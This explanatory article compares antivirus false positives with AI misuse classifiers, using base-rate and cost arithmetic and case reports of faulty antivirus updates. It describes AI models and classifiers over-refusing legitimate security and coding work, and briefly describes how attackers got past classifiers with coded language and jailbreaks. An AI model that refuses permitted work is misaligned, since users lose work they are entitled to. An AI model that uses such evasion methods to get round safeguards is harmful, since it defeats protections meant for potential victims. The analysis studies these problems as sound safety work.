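# Antivirus false positives and their lessons for AI misuse classifiers

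## How antivirus scanners and AI misuse classifiers reach a verdict

Antivirus software checks the files on a computer for malware (programs that steal data, spy on people, extort money or destroy things) and stops any it identifies as harmful. A misuse classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's reply, would help someone do harm. Both sometimes let harmful things through and sometimes stop harmless ones, an error called a false positive. Antivirus companies have worked on false positives for decades. AI companies encountered them more recently, when their models became good enough at hacking that the companies began to block requests for malicious code, and in doing so also blocked programmers and security staff doing ordinary work.

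An antivirus scanner can mistake a Windows system file for malware if the file happens to match one of its patterns for known malware. The scanner then moves the file into quarantine, which stops it from running but lets the user restore it. If Windows needs that file to start, the computer stops working, as happened to customers of the antivirus company McAfee in 2010. *Endurance Test* (2016), by the German testing laboratory AV-TEST, called an alarm on a Windows system file a classic false positive.

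The AI mistake dates from July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn its model Claude Fable 5 in June, after Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and the US government put export controls on it. The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The trade site it-daily reported one such case in *False Positives*, in which a search of source code for unused lines triggered a switch to an older model.

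### From file to verdict

A scanner has roughly four ways to judge a file. The oldest is the signature, a pattern that the product matches against files to recognise known malware. The strictest signature is a hash, a short string computed from every byte of a file, so changing one byte changes the hash. A looser signature matches a stretch of code shared by a whole family of malware. It catches variants that a hash would miss, but it can also flag a harmless program that contains the same code. Antivirus products also use hashes to recognise clean files. According to AV-TEST, they keep databases of these hashes, now usually called allowlists, and a file on the list passes almost instantly. Known clean files therefore seldom cause false alarms.

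A heuristic rule describes what malware tends to look like and doesn't require a match to a known sample. Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus product built into Windows, includes an engine that uses such rules. Malware authors respond by packing their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code so that it is unrecognisable until it runs. Defender therefore also runs files in an emulator, a simulated environment where they can unpack themselves, and scans what appears in memory.

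A learned model replaces the hand-written rule with weights fitted to large numbers of harmful and harmless files. The inputs Microsoft listed in *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) were the file's name, size, number of sections, packing technology, partial hashes of its contents and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. None of these is enough by itself to show that a file is malicious, since an ordinary installer is also compressed and so has high entropy. The model combines them into a score, and the file counts as malicious if the score passes a threshold.

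If checks on the machine are inconclusive, the scanner consults the vendor's servers. *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes this process for Microsoft's scanner. Defender deals with common malware on the machine itself. In relatively rare cases, it sends metadata about the file to cloud models, which respond within milliseconds. In rarer cases still, the cloud service requests the file itself. Defender can hold a suspicious file until the larger models respond, so the file may open with a slight delay. Even after a file passes, Defender monitors what it does when it runs.

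After flagging a file, an antivirus product can warn the user, block the file from running, quarantine it, remove the malicious part or delete it. The settings for these actions are separate from detection. Microsoft explains that every threat in Defender has an alert level from low to severe, and that an administrator can choose a different action for each level. If the administrator doesn't choose one, Defender takes the action specified in the update definition, according to Microsoft's reference page for the setting. A single faulty update can therefore cause both a wrong verdict and a drastic response.

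The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the scanner does with the file. A needless warning wastes a moment of the user's time. Quarantine is more disruptive, but the user can restore the file within 90 days, after which Defender deletes it, according to Microsoft. Overriding the verdict is also risky, because Defender's "Allow" option lets through every future file that triggers the same detection, including any real malware.

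### From request to verdict

A misuse classifier is usually a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. The main model may also decline a harmful request because of its own training. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its design is more relevant here than its error rates. The classifier first scores the prompt alone. If the prompt passes, the main model starts to answer, and the classifier checks each new batch of tokens (word fragments) together with the prompt. An earlier version checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it with coded language. In one illustration, a user asks how to make "winter's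 breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The reply seems whimsical unless the reader knows from clues in the prompt that it is about hydrochloric acid.

Running a good classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter one in front. It screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a model that uses more compute. Because a flag at this stage only triggers a second check, the lighter classifier can often be wrong without any user noticing. In the final version, it is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade for Google's models with two thresholds. The probe decides exchanges with very low or very high scores, and those in between go to a larger model.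 Defender divides the work between the local machine and the cloud in much the same way.

Some classifiers work from written rules. OpenAI has one that takes a policy as text and reasons about whether a request breaks it. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that staff can change the policy in production faster than they could retrain a classifier.

On the Fable models, the screening covers everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A programmer can therefore trigger a block by opening a project whose files the classifier flags. *False Positives* lists "hook" and "unsafe" among the trigger words, and "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust. Users inferred these triggers without seeing the system's scores, but their inferences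 are consistent with how the screening works.

Once the classifier flags a request, the provider again has a choice of actions:

- **Refusal.** The block can come before the reply begins or partway through it. Anthropic, in *Refusals and fallback*, tells developers to discard a reply that stops partway.
- **Fallback.** The provider sends the flagged request to a less capable model. For cybersecurity requests to Fable this is currently Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.
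- **Account limits.** The provider restricts the user as well as the request. OpenAI, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), listed escalation for enforcement alongside blocking and rerouting.

Anthropic sets the response to a flag separately for each model and policy area. For instance, an attempt to extract Fable's hidden reasoning gets a refusal with no fallback, while Opus answers a request that looks like exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). A wrong flag harms the user much less in the second case, somewhat as quarantining a safe file does less harm than deleting it.

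Account limits are harsher. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer's organisation has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model also refuses more readily for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Earlier flags probably feed into that assessment, in which case one false alarm makes another more likely.

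### Counting the mistakes

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless file or request that the system classifies as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it classifies as harmless. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic deliberately accepts extra false positives by blocking some requests that it expects to be harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

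The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags. In AV-TEST's trial of home products, the worst result for ordinary file scans was 98 false alarms on 7.7 million clean files, or about 0.0013% (one file in 79,000). AV-TEST could calculate this rate because it knew the files were clean.

Figures for AI classifiers usually give the share of all exchanges flagged, including any that really were harmful, rather than the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, against 0.38% for its predecessor. As long as harmful exchanges are rare, the false positive rate can be at most about as high as this share. An average over all traffic can also hide a high false positive rate on one kind of request. The Gemini researchers therefore measured the rate separately on hard negatives,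 which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. That rate is the relevant one for a security team, because nearly all of its requests resemble harmful ones.

Whether a block counts as a false positive depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it is trained to catch. Suppose a company hires someone to test its security by breaking into its network, and Fable's classifier blocks the tester's request. The work is harmless, so the block is a false positive in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic intends to block penetration testing on Fable 5, whoever asks, until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users, so under the scope definition the classifier worked correctly. A provider that uses the scope definition will report fewer false alarms than its customers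 experience.

### Where a file and a request differ

A file has the same bytes on every machine, so once an analyst has established that a particular Windows component is clean, a scanner can use its hash to clear it on every computer with that version. A request to an AI model is usually new. Someone asking for help with a bug pastes in their own code, and the classifier scores it together with the rest of the conversation, so the same sentence can get a different verdict in another conversation. Anthropic stores hashes of conversations after a fallback, but only for about an hour, and only to send later turns straight to the model that answered. These hashes don't record whether the original flag was right.

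The contrast is weaker for new software. AV-TEST's collection of clean files was growing by tens of thousands a day in 2016, and each of those files was at some point missing from every allowlist. A scanner has to judge a small developer's new build much as a classifier judges a prompt, without an allowlist entry to rely on.

The second difference is that whether a security request is harmful often depends on who is making it. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, is harmful on nearly any computer, whoever put it there. Security requests are often dual use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. The standard example is scanning code for vulnerabilities, which a defender wants to fix and an attacker wants to exploit. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Small changes of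 wording move a request between them. Debugging is benign, debugging malware is prohibited, and reverse-engineering malware to see how it works is benign. For high-risk work such as exploit development, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request seldom proves either, so Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the screening for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Antivirus companies also deal with dual-use tools, such as remote-control software that both support staff and intruders use, but these are a smaller part of their work.

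The harm of a request also depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic aims to let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities that these models can find, but to stop it from finding ones they cannot. The right verdict on the same request may therefore change when a competitor releases a better model, whereas a malicious file remains harmful even if other malware improves.

Users can also combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow, as OpenAI notes in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra. Malware can arrive in pieces too, but the pieces eventually have to run on the victim's computer, where a scanner can observe their combined behaviour. An AI provider may see only some of the steps. This gives providers a reason to judge accounts as well as single requests, and it makes misjudging an account more serious.

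A company can undo a misuse classifier's mistakes more easily than an antivirus product's. The classifier runs on servers, so if a new version blocks too much, the provider can restore the old one or move the threshold without the customer installing anything. An antivirus product acts on the customer's machine, and withdrawing a faulty update does not restore a system file it has already quarantined. If the computer cannot start, it cannot download the correction, and somebody may have to repair it by hand.

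AI providers do not always get the full benefit of this. Their models also run on other companies' clouds, and when Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it listed the update as complete on its own apps and platform but still to come on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Account limits also outlast the classifier error that caused them. OpenAI's last seven days unless the customer gets support staff to lift them sooner.

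## Theory: why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose an AI company receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 990 out of roughly 101,000, or about 1%.

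### From the base rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all items that are harmful before any screening), *d* the detection rate (the share of harmful items that the system catches) and *f* the false positive rate. A share *bd* of all items is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* is harmless and flagged, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

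When *b* is tiny, better detection barely improves precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests in the example would add only ten correct blocks to the 990. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 9%. A precision of one half, meaning as many correct blocks as false ones, would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

The same classifier performs very differently at other base rates:

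| Base rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 990,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |

In 1999, Stefan Axelsson applied this calculation to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare break-ins are. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a system flagged all 20 of those records and had a false positive rate of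 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed intrusions do. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Several systems with published test results had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best signature-based ones came close to the target.

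Axelsson was worried that the people reading the alarms would stop trusting them. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. A misuse classifier that blocks automatically takes effect whether or not an operator trusts it, so low precision instead harms the users whose requests it wrongly blocks.

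The same arithmetic applies to detectors for AI systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors for AI agents that have followed instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an e-mail. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a clean one about 88% of the time, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, its precision would be about 80% on a test set in which half the sessions were hijacked. In the eleven evaluations the paper audits, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, so precision in those tests is a poor guide to precision in use. For detectors of deepfake fraud, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the sensible proposal to state the base rate along with the precision.

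A second check can raise precision because harmful requests make up a larger share of flagged requests than of all requests. Suppose the 101,000 flagged requests in the invented example went to a second classifier with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first's. It would block 980 harmful requests and only 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. In practice the gain will be smaller. Classifiers often flag a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, so the second classifier will probably make the same mistake as the first. Counting flags against an account has the same weakness. Several flags are strong evidence against a random user but much weaker evidence against a professional malware analyst.

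### When it pays to block a probably harmless request

Precision doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. A false block might delay a programmer by ten minutes, while a missed request might help someone break into a hospital. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for such decisions, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it in a few steps.

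Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given what the classifier knows about it. Let $C_{fp}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_{fp}$. Allowing the request is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{fn}$. Blocking is cheaper when $(1-p)C_{fp} < p\,C_{fn}$, which rearranges to

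$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, blocking is the better choice for any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that threshold are harmless.

Banks face the same decision. Elkan noted that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even if it is most likely legitimate. The probability of fraud that justifies a refusal falls as the possible loss grows. With Elkan's illustrative figures for lost money and annoyed customers, the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment once that probability reaches about 4%, but a 100-dollar payment only at about 15%.

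This is the strongest argument for accepting many false positives. In the invented example, a blocked request has on average a 1% chance of being harmful, ten times the 0.1% threshold. If each false block counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 999, the 1,000 harmful requests would do 999,000 units of harm without the classifier. With it, the false blocks do about 100,000 units and the ten misses about 10,000. The total falls by almost nine tenths, even though 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes.

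Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, made the corresponding argument for intrusion detection. They objected that a required false alarm level such as Axelsson's is an incomplete measure, and included the costs of errors in their analysis. They used data from a 1998 trial for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts, and assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%. By the formula for precision, about three in four alarms at that setting are false, but responding to them still costs less than ignoring them.

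The rule requires the true probability of harm, and a classifier's raw score may be far from it. Training data often contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. Elkan derived the correction for such a change in base rate, assuming that harmful requests look the same in training as in use, and that harmless ones do too. Suppose a classifier is trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, and its scores are accurate for that mix. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.009%, well below the 0.1% threshold. Only scores above about 99% would justify a block, even if a miss is treated as 999 times as bad as a false block.

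### Where the cost argument weakens

The conclusion depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false block, which people can reasonably dispute. The classifier in the invented example makes 101 false blocks for every correct one, so it does more good than harm only if a miss is more than 101 times as harmful as a false block. Two people who put that ratio at 1,000 and at 50 could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether to run the classifier. Errors in the base rate matter just as much because, as Ling and Sheng point out, doubling the base rate has the same effect as doubling the harm from a miss.

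With a very high cost ratio, the best policy can be to treat everything as a threat. Under Ulvila and Gaffney's assumptions, once more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to treat every session as an intrusion, whatever the detector reports. In the invented example, about 1 in 10 million of the requests that pass the classifier is harmful. If a miss were more than about 10 million times as bad as a false block, the best policy would be to block all of those requests too, which means shutting down the service. Someone who thinks a single miss could cause a catastrophe might well choose a ratio that high.

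Ulvila and Gaffney advise organisations to estimate the costs of false positives and misses from their own experience. That is harder for an AI company, because much of the harm falls on the users it wrongly blocks and the victims of attacks it misses.

Another difficulty is choosing a baseline for the costs. Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. For example, the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data assigned the bank a cost for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Counting the whole damage of an attack as the cost of a miss would be a similar mistake, because the relevant cost is only the damage beyond what the attacker would have done if the model had refused.

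Anthropic makes this comparison in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards). One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used Java software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

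If nine in ten of the attackers the hypothetical classifier blocks get equally good help elsewhere, a cost ratio of 999 falls to about 100, and the classifier then does more harm than good.

How far this applies depends on how good the alternatives are. Lawfare reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind the frontier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the gap had become small for a new model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). A miss therefore does the most harm in the months when only closed models have a given ability, and several months is still long enough for an attacker to do a lot of damage.

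Harmless users can also switch to another model. teiss reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse data from a break-in after leading US models declined the task. A false block harms the user less if a good substitute is available, although the provider may lose a customer. If security staff leave and attackers stay, the base rate of misuse rises, which raises the classifier's precision even though the classifier has not improved.

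A false block can also do far more harm than wasting the user's time. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can choose tools without such restrictions. Suppose that one false block in 100 allowed an attack as damaging as the one a miss would cause. A miss would then be at most 100 times as harmful as an average false block, and the invented classifier would do slightly more harm than good. Even a small chance that a false block keeps a defender from stopping an attack can therefore remove the justification for a wide margin.

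### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms can fall almost entirely on one group. Suppose 1% of requests are security work, and the classifier blocks 10% of the harmless ones but no other harmless requests. The overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%. But someone who makes 50 harmless security requests a day gets about five blocks, while a programmer who never does security work gets none.

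In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in a probe they built for an AI model at the company Reflection AI. At one threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests. The gap per request is probably wider, because a coding session can contain many requests. A higher threshold reduced the rates to 0.09% (only three sessions) and 2.00%, but did not close the gap.

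Longer sessions are also more likely to contain a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and its mistakes are independent, a harmless session of 500 exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged, since a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

In its simple form, the cost rule gives the same total whether 100,000 false blocks fall on 100,000 people or on a few thousand. This probably understates the harm when the blocks are concentrated, because one block a month is a nuisance, but five a day could make the tool useless for the job.

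The base rate also differs between groups. If all 1,000 harmful requests in the invented example are among the million security requests, 1 in 1,000 of those is harmful, which is the threshold at a cost ratio of 999. At any higher ratio, the rule would mean blocking every security request without reading it. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it feared that misuse could be catastrophic.

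Information about the user can change whether a flagged request should be blocked. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful security requests and blocks 10% of harmless ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. For an unknown user, that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 1%, which justifies a block if allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. But if the provider has checked a user's identity and work, it may have good reason to think that only 1 in 100,000 requests from such users is harmful. A flag then raises the probability to only about 0.01%, and by the same rule the request should be allowed.

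## Case reports: security updates that broke working computers

The cost rule requires a figure for the harm of a false positive. In antivirus work, that harm ranges from a few minutes of one person's time to the loss of thousands of computers at once. The false positive rate hardly reflects this difference. A scanner that wrongly flagged one of AV-TEST's 7.7 million clean files would have a rate of about 0.00001%, whether the file was an old game or part of Windows.

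### McAfee's update of 21 April 2010

In 2010 McAfee sent its corporate customers new malware definitions every day in files called DATs. It released DAT 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 21 April. According to McAfee's statement in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010), the update was supposed to detect W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacked Windows system programs and hid in the computer's memory. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* described the virus as a relatively minor threat.

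The new definitions also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs many of the system's background services. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a technical support blog post by a McAfee customer, reports that a McAfee engineer later told a group of customers, including Jason, that the definitions were so loose that they matched svchost.exe as well as the virus. The security researcher Johannes Ullrich told Krebs on Security (2010) that malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, which may explain why a rule for this virus also matched the clean file.

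McAfee's VirusScan quarantined svchost.exe and, on some machines, deleted it. Windows XP restarts when svchost.exe fails and cannot start properly without it, so many computers rebooted repeatedly. Others kept running but lost their network connection, according to a Microsoft alert relayed to administrators in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (Newton, 2010).

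Losing network access made the repair much slower. Many companies had distributed the update with ePolicy Orchestrator, McAfee's tool for managing large numbers of computers. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) pointed out that day that the tool could not undo the damage because it could no longer reach the affected machines. McAfee withdrew the file within hours and released a corrected one, DAT 5959, which protected computers that had not yet updated but did not restore svchost.exe on the others.

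Technicians therefore had to visit most of the machines in person. McAfee's instructions, reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), were to download a repair tool on a working computer, copy it to a portable drive and run it on each affected machine, if necessary in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows for repairs). Some of the affected computers could not read USB drives either. The tool switched off the faulty detection, then looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and, failing that, in quarantine. One of Bruneau's readers repaired some machines remotely with a script that ran each time they restarted, but this worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

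Steve Shillingford, chief executive of the forensics firm Solera Networks, estimated that each computer needed 30 minutes of manual work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. He also described a multinational company where 50,000 computers went into the reboot loop, as reported in InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. If both figures are right, that company needed about 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 working years.

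McAfee refused to say how many computers the update disabled. It estimated that the problem affected fewer than 0.5% of its business accounts and an even smaller share of home users. IEEE Spectrum mentioned guesses as high as 300,000 machines. That is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it had, so the guess may have been calculated from the company's percentage. The percentage isn't very informative about the number of computers, because one business account can cover a single computer or 50,000.

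InformationWeek reported that the faulty McAfee update led a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island to stop treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms and forced police in Kentucky to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. A reader of Channel Futures' *McAfee Apologizes for Killing Windows* posted a notice from a large hospital system that had lost about 8,000 computers. Attackers also exploited the confusion. Prince (2010) reported in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* that when a researcher at the antivirus company ESET searched Google for information about the fault, three of the first ten results were malicious.

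### How the update passed McAfee's tests

McAfee's first statement said that the update had passed its quality tests. By the next evening its head of support, Barry McPherson, had blamed a recent change to the test environment, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). The engineer who met Jason's group said that an employee who had worked there for about 15 years had altered the environment to match a defence customer's systems, and nobody had restored the standard setup. The tests therefore did not show how the update would affect Windows XP Service Pack 3. This account of the engineer's talk is second-hand, but it fits McPherson's statement.

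The fault affected only computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 and VirusScan 8.7 with an option called "Scan Processes on Enable" switched on. McAfee stressed that this option was off by default. However, according to IT World Canada, the British support firm Centrality found that upgrading to the latest ePolicy Orchestrator switched it on in most cases. A vendor that tests only its default settings can easily miss such a fault, because customers' settings depend on years of upgrades.

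McAfee promised additional checks for any release that affects critical system files. According to Jason, the engineer said that each DAT would now go through McAfee's main laboratory, a second laboratory and the company's own IT department before release. Automatic controls would stop anyone from leaving the test environment in an altered state. Customers would be able to send McAfee a copy of their standard installation for testing updates. McAfee also planned to put critical system files on an allowlist through Artemis, its cloud service for checking files.

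The engineer also admitted that McAfee had no quick way to recall a bad DAT. The company distributed its updates through many mirror servers, so it had no central source to switch off.

McAfee offered to reimburse home users for "reasonable expenses" such as a visit from a technician. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) suggested this might set a precedent, because security companies rarely paid for damage from false positives. Business customers got a year's subscription to a service that checked their McAfee setup. McAfee expected the episode to cost it at least one or two cents a share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*. The offer apparently did not cover lost business, so customers bore most of the cost. A vendor has less reason to pay for testing when it doesn't have to cover the whole loss.

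### The earlier failure, and a later one

McAfee had promised to improve its testing once before. On Friday 10 March 2006 it released DAT 4715, which flagged hundreds of legitimate programs, including Microsoft Excel, as an obscure Windows 95 virus called W95/CTX. The effect was worst at businesses where administrators had set VirusScan to delete threats automatically and had to restore the programs from backups (Naraine, 2006, *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*). Companies that used quarantine could recover their files, but administrators using the corporate product could not do this remotely until McAfee released a separate tool four days later.

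The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet security problems, published accounts from administrators in *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006). One administrator counted more than 3,700 quarantined files with 297 different names. Another mistook the alarms for a virus outbreak and ordered a scan of every machine on the network, which quarantined hundreds more files per machine. An administrator whose scanner was flagging an original Microsoft Office CD suspected instead that McAfee's new detection rule was probably wrong, because the company had just improved its detection of several W95/CTX variants.

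The fault appeared only in scans that a user starts or schedules, not in the scanner that checks files as programs open them. Seltzer (2006), in *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing*, argued that McAfee would have found it by scanning several typical Windows computers. McAfee corrected the DAT in under five hours. Its director of operations for virus research, Joe Telafici, said the company was reviewing how it developed and tested signatures, according to CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch*. Any changes that followed did not prevent a worse failure four years later.

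Artemis, which McAfee had chosen as a safeguard after 2010, caused false alarms in July 2013. A server fault made it flag legitimate files as malicious, including Cisco telephone software, according to reader reports in *McAfee Artemis/GTI File Reputation False Positive* (Ullrich, 2013). This time McAfee could shut down its cloud servers while it fixed the fault, without waiting for every customer to install a correction. But it could not restore files remotely, and one administrator found that neither of its recovery methods worked on computers that had already shut down.

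### Similar mistakes at other vendors

On 17 May 2007, an update caused Symantec's Norton products to wrongly detect two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as the Haxdoor trojan. The error affected certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP Service Pack 2, according to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007). The computers kept working until someone restarted them, then failed with a blue screen. Symantec blamed an automated process it had used for many years and estimated that the error affected at most 50,000 computers. The Register (2007) reported that some critics thought the number was higher. The Chinese antivirus company Rising said that 7,000 affected users had contacted it for help.

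On 19 September 2012, Sophos's scanner began to flag software updaters as malware, including the one that delivered its own definitions. Sophos quickly released a fix, but a reader told The Register (2012) that the quarantined updater could not install it. Users had to switch off part of the scanner before they could update. An administrator quoted in iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* said that the scanner had also deleted the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other products from hundreds of computers. Those programs would then miss their security updates, leaving the computers easier to attack.

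Sophos had a 12-step testing procedure and checked its updates against tens of millions of files. Sophos said that an analyst wrote the rule incorrectly, a reviewer missed the mistake, somebody misread the test results, and the test environments did not match. It responded by extending its false positive tests and making staff rerun every test after a critical error. It also planned to replace automatic deletion with a quarantine from which users could recover files, according to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors*.

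On 24 April 2017, Webroot's scanner quarantined legitimate Windows files as a trojan and blocked Facebook as a phishing site. Webroot said the faulty rule was live for only 13 minutes, but by then the scanner had already quarantined files on many customers' machines.

Microsoft Defender made a comparable mistake on 30 April 2026, when it removed DigiCert root certificates from Windows computers. DigiCert vouches for the identity of websites and software publishers. Windows accepts a DigiCert certificate only if the matching root certificate is on its trusted list, so removing a root leaves Windows unable to verify the genuine websites and programs that depend on it. Microsoft had written the detection rule after a real breach, but the rule also caught legitimate certificates.

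As with svchost.exe, attackers were abusing something that Windows also relies on, so a slightly too broad rule matched both. This error should have been easier to catch, because Microsoft maintains the list of roots that Windows trusts. That list is far shorter than any list of clean files, and Microsoft could have checked the new detection against every entry.

On 2 September 2026, Defender blocked Google Search links. This kind of mistake can annoy many people, but the links work again once the vendor corrects the verdict, and no files need to be restored.

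### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

An update can also disable a computer without misclassifying any file. Naraine reported that a Trend Micro update in April 2005 drove some machines to 100% processor use and could lock them up. In 2012 a Symantec update crashed Windows XP computers after the company's compatibility tests failed to catch the problem. eWeek's *Symantec Explains Why an Antivirus Update Crashed Windows XP Machines* reports that one Dutch company had to close a laboratory.

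CrowdStrike caused a far larger failure of this kind on 19 July 2024. It sent a faulty content update to Falcon, its security software for businesses, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

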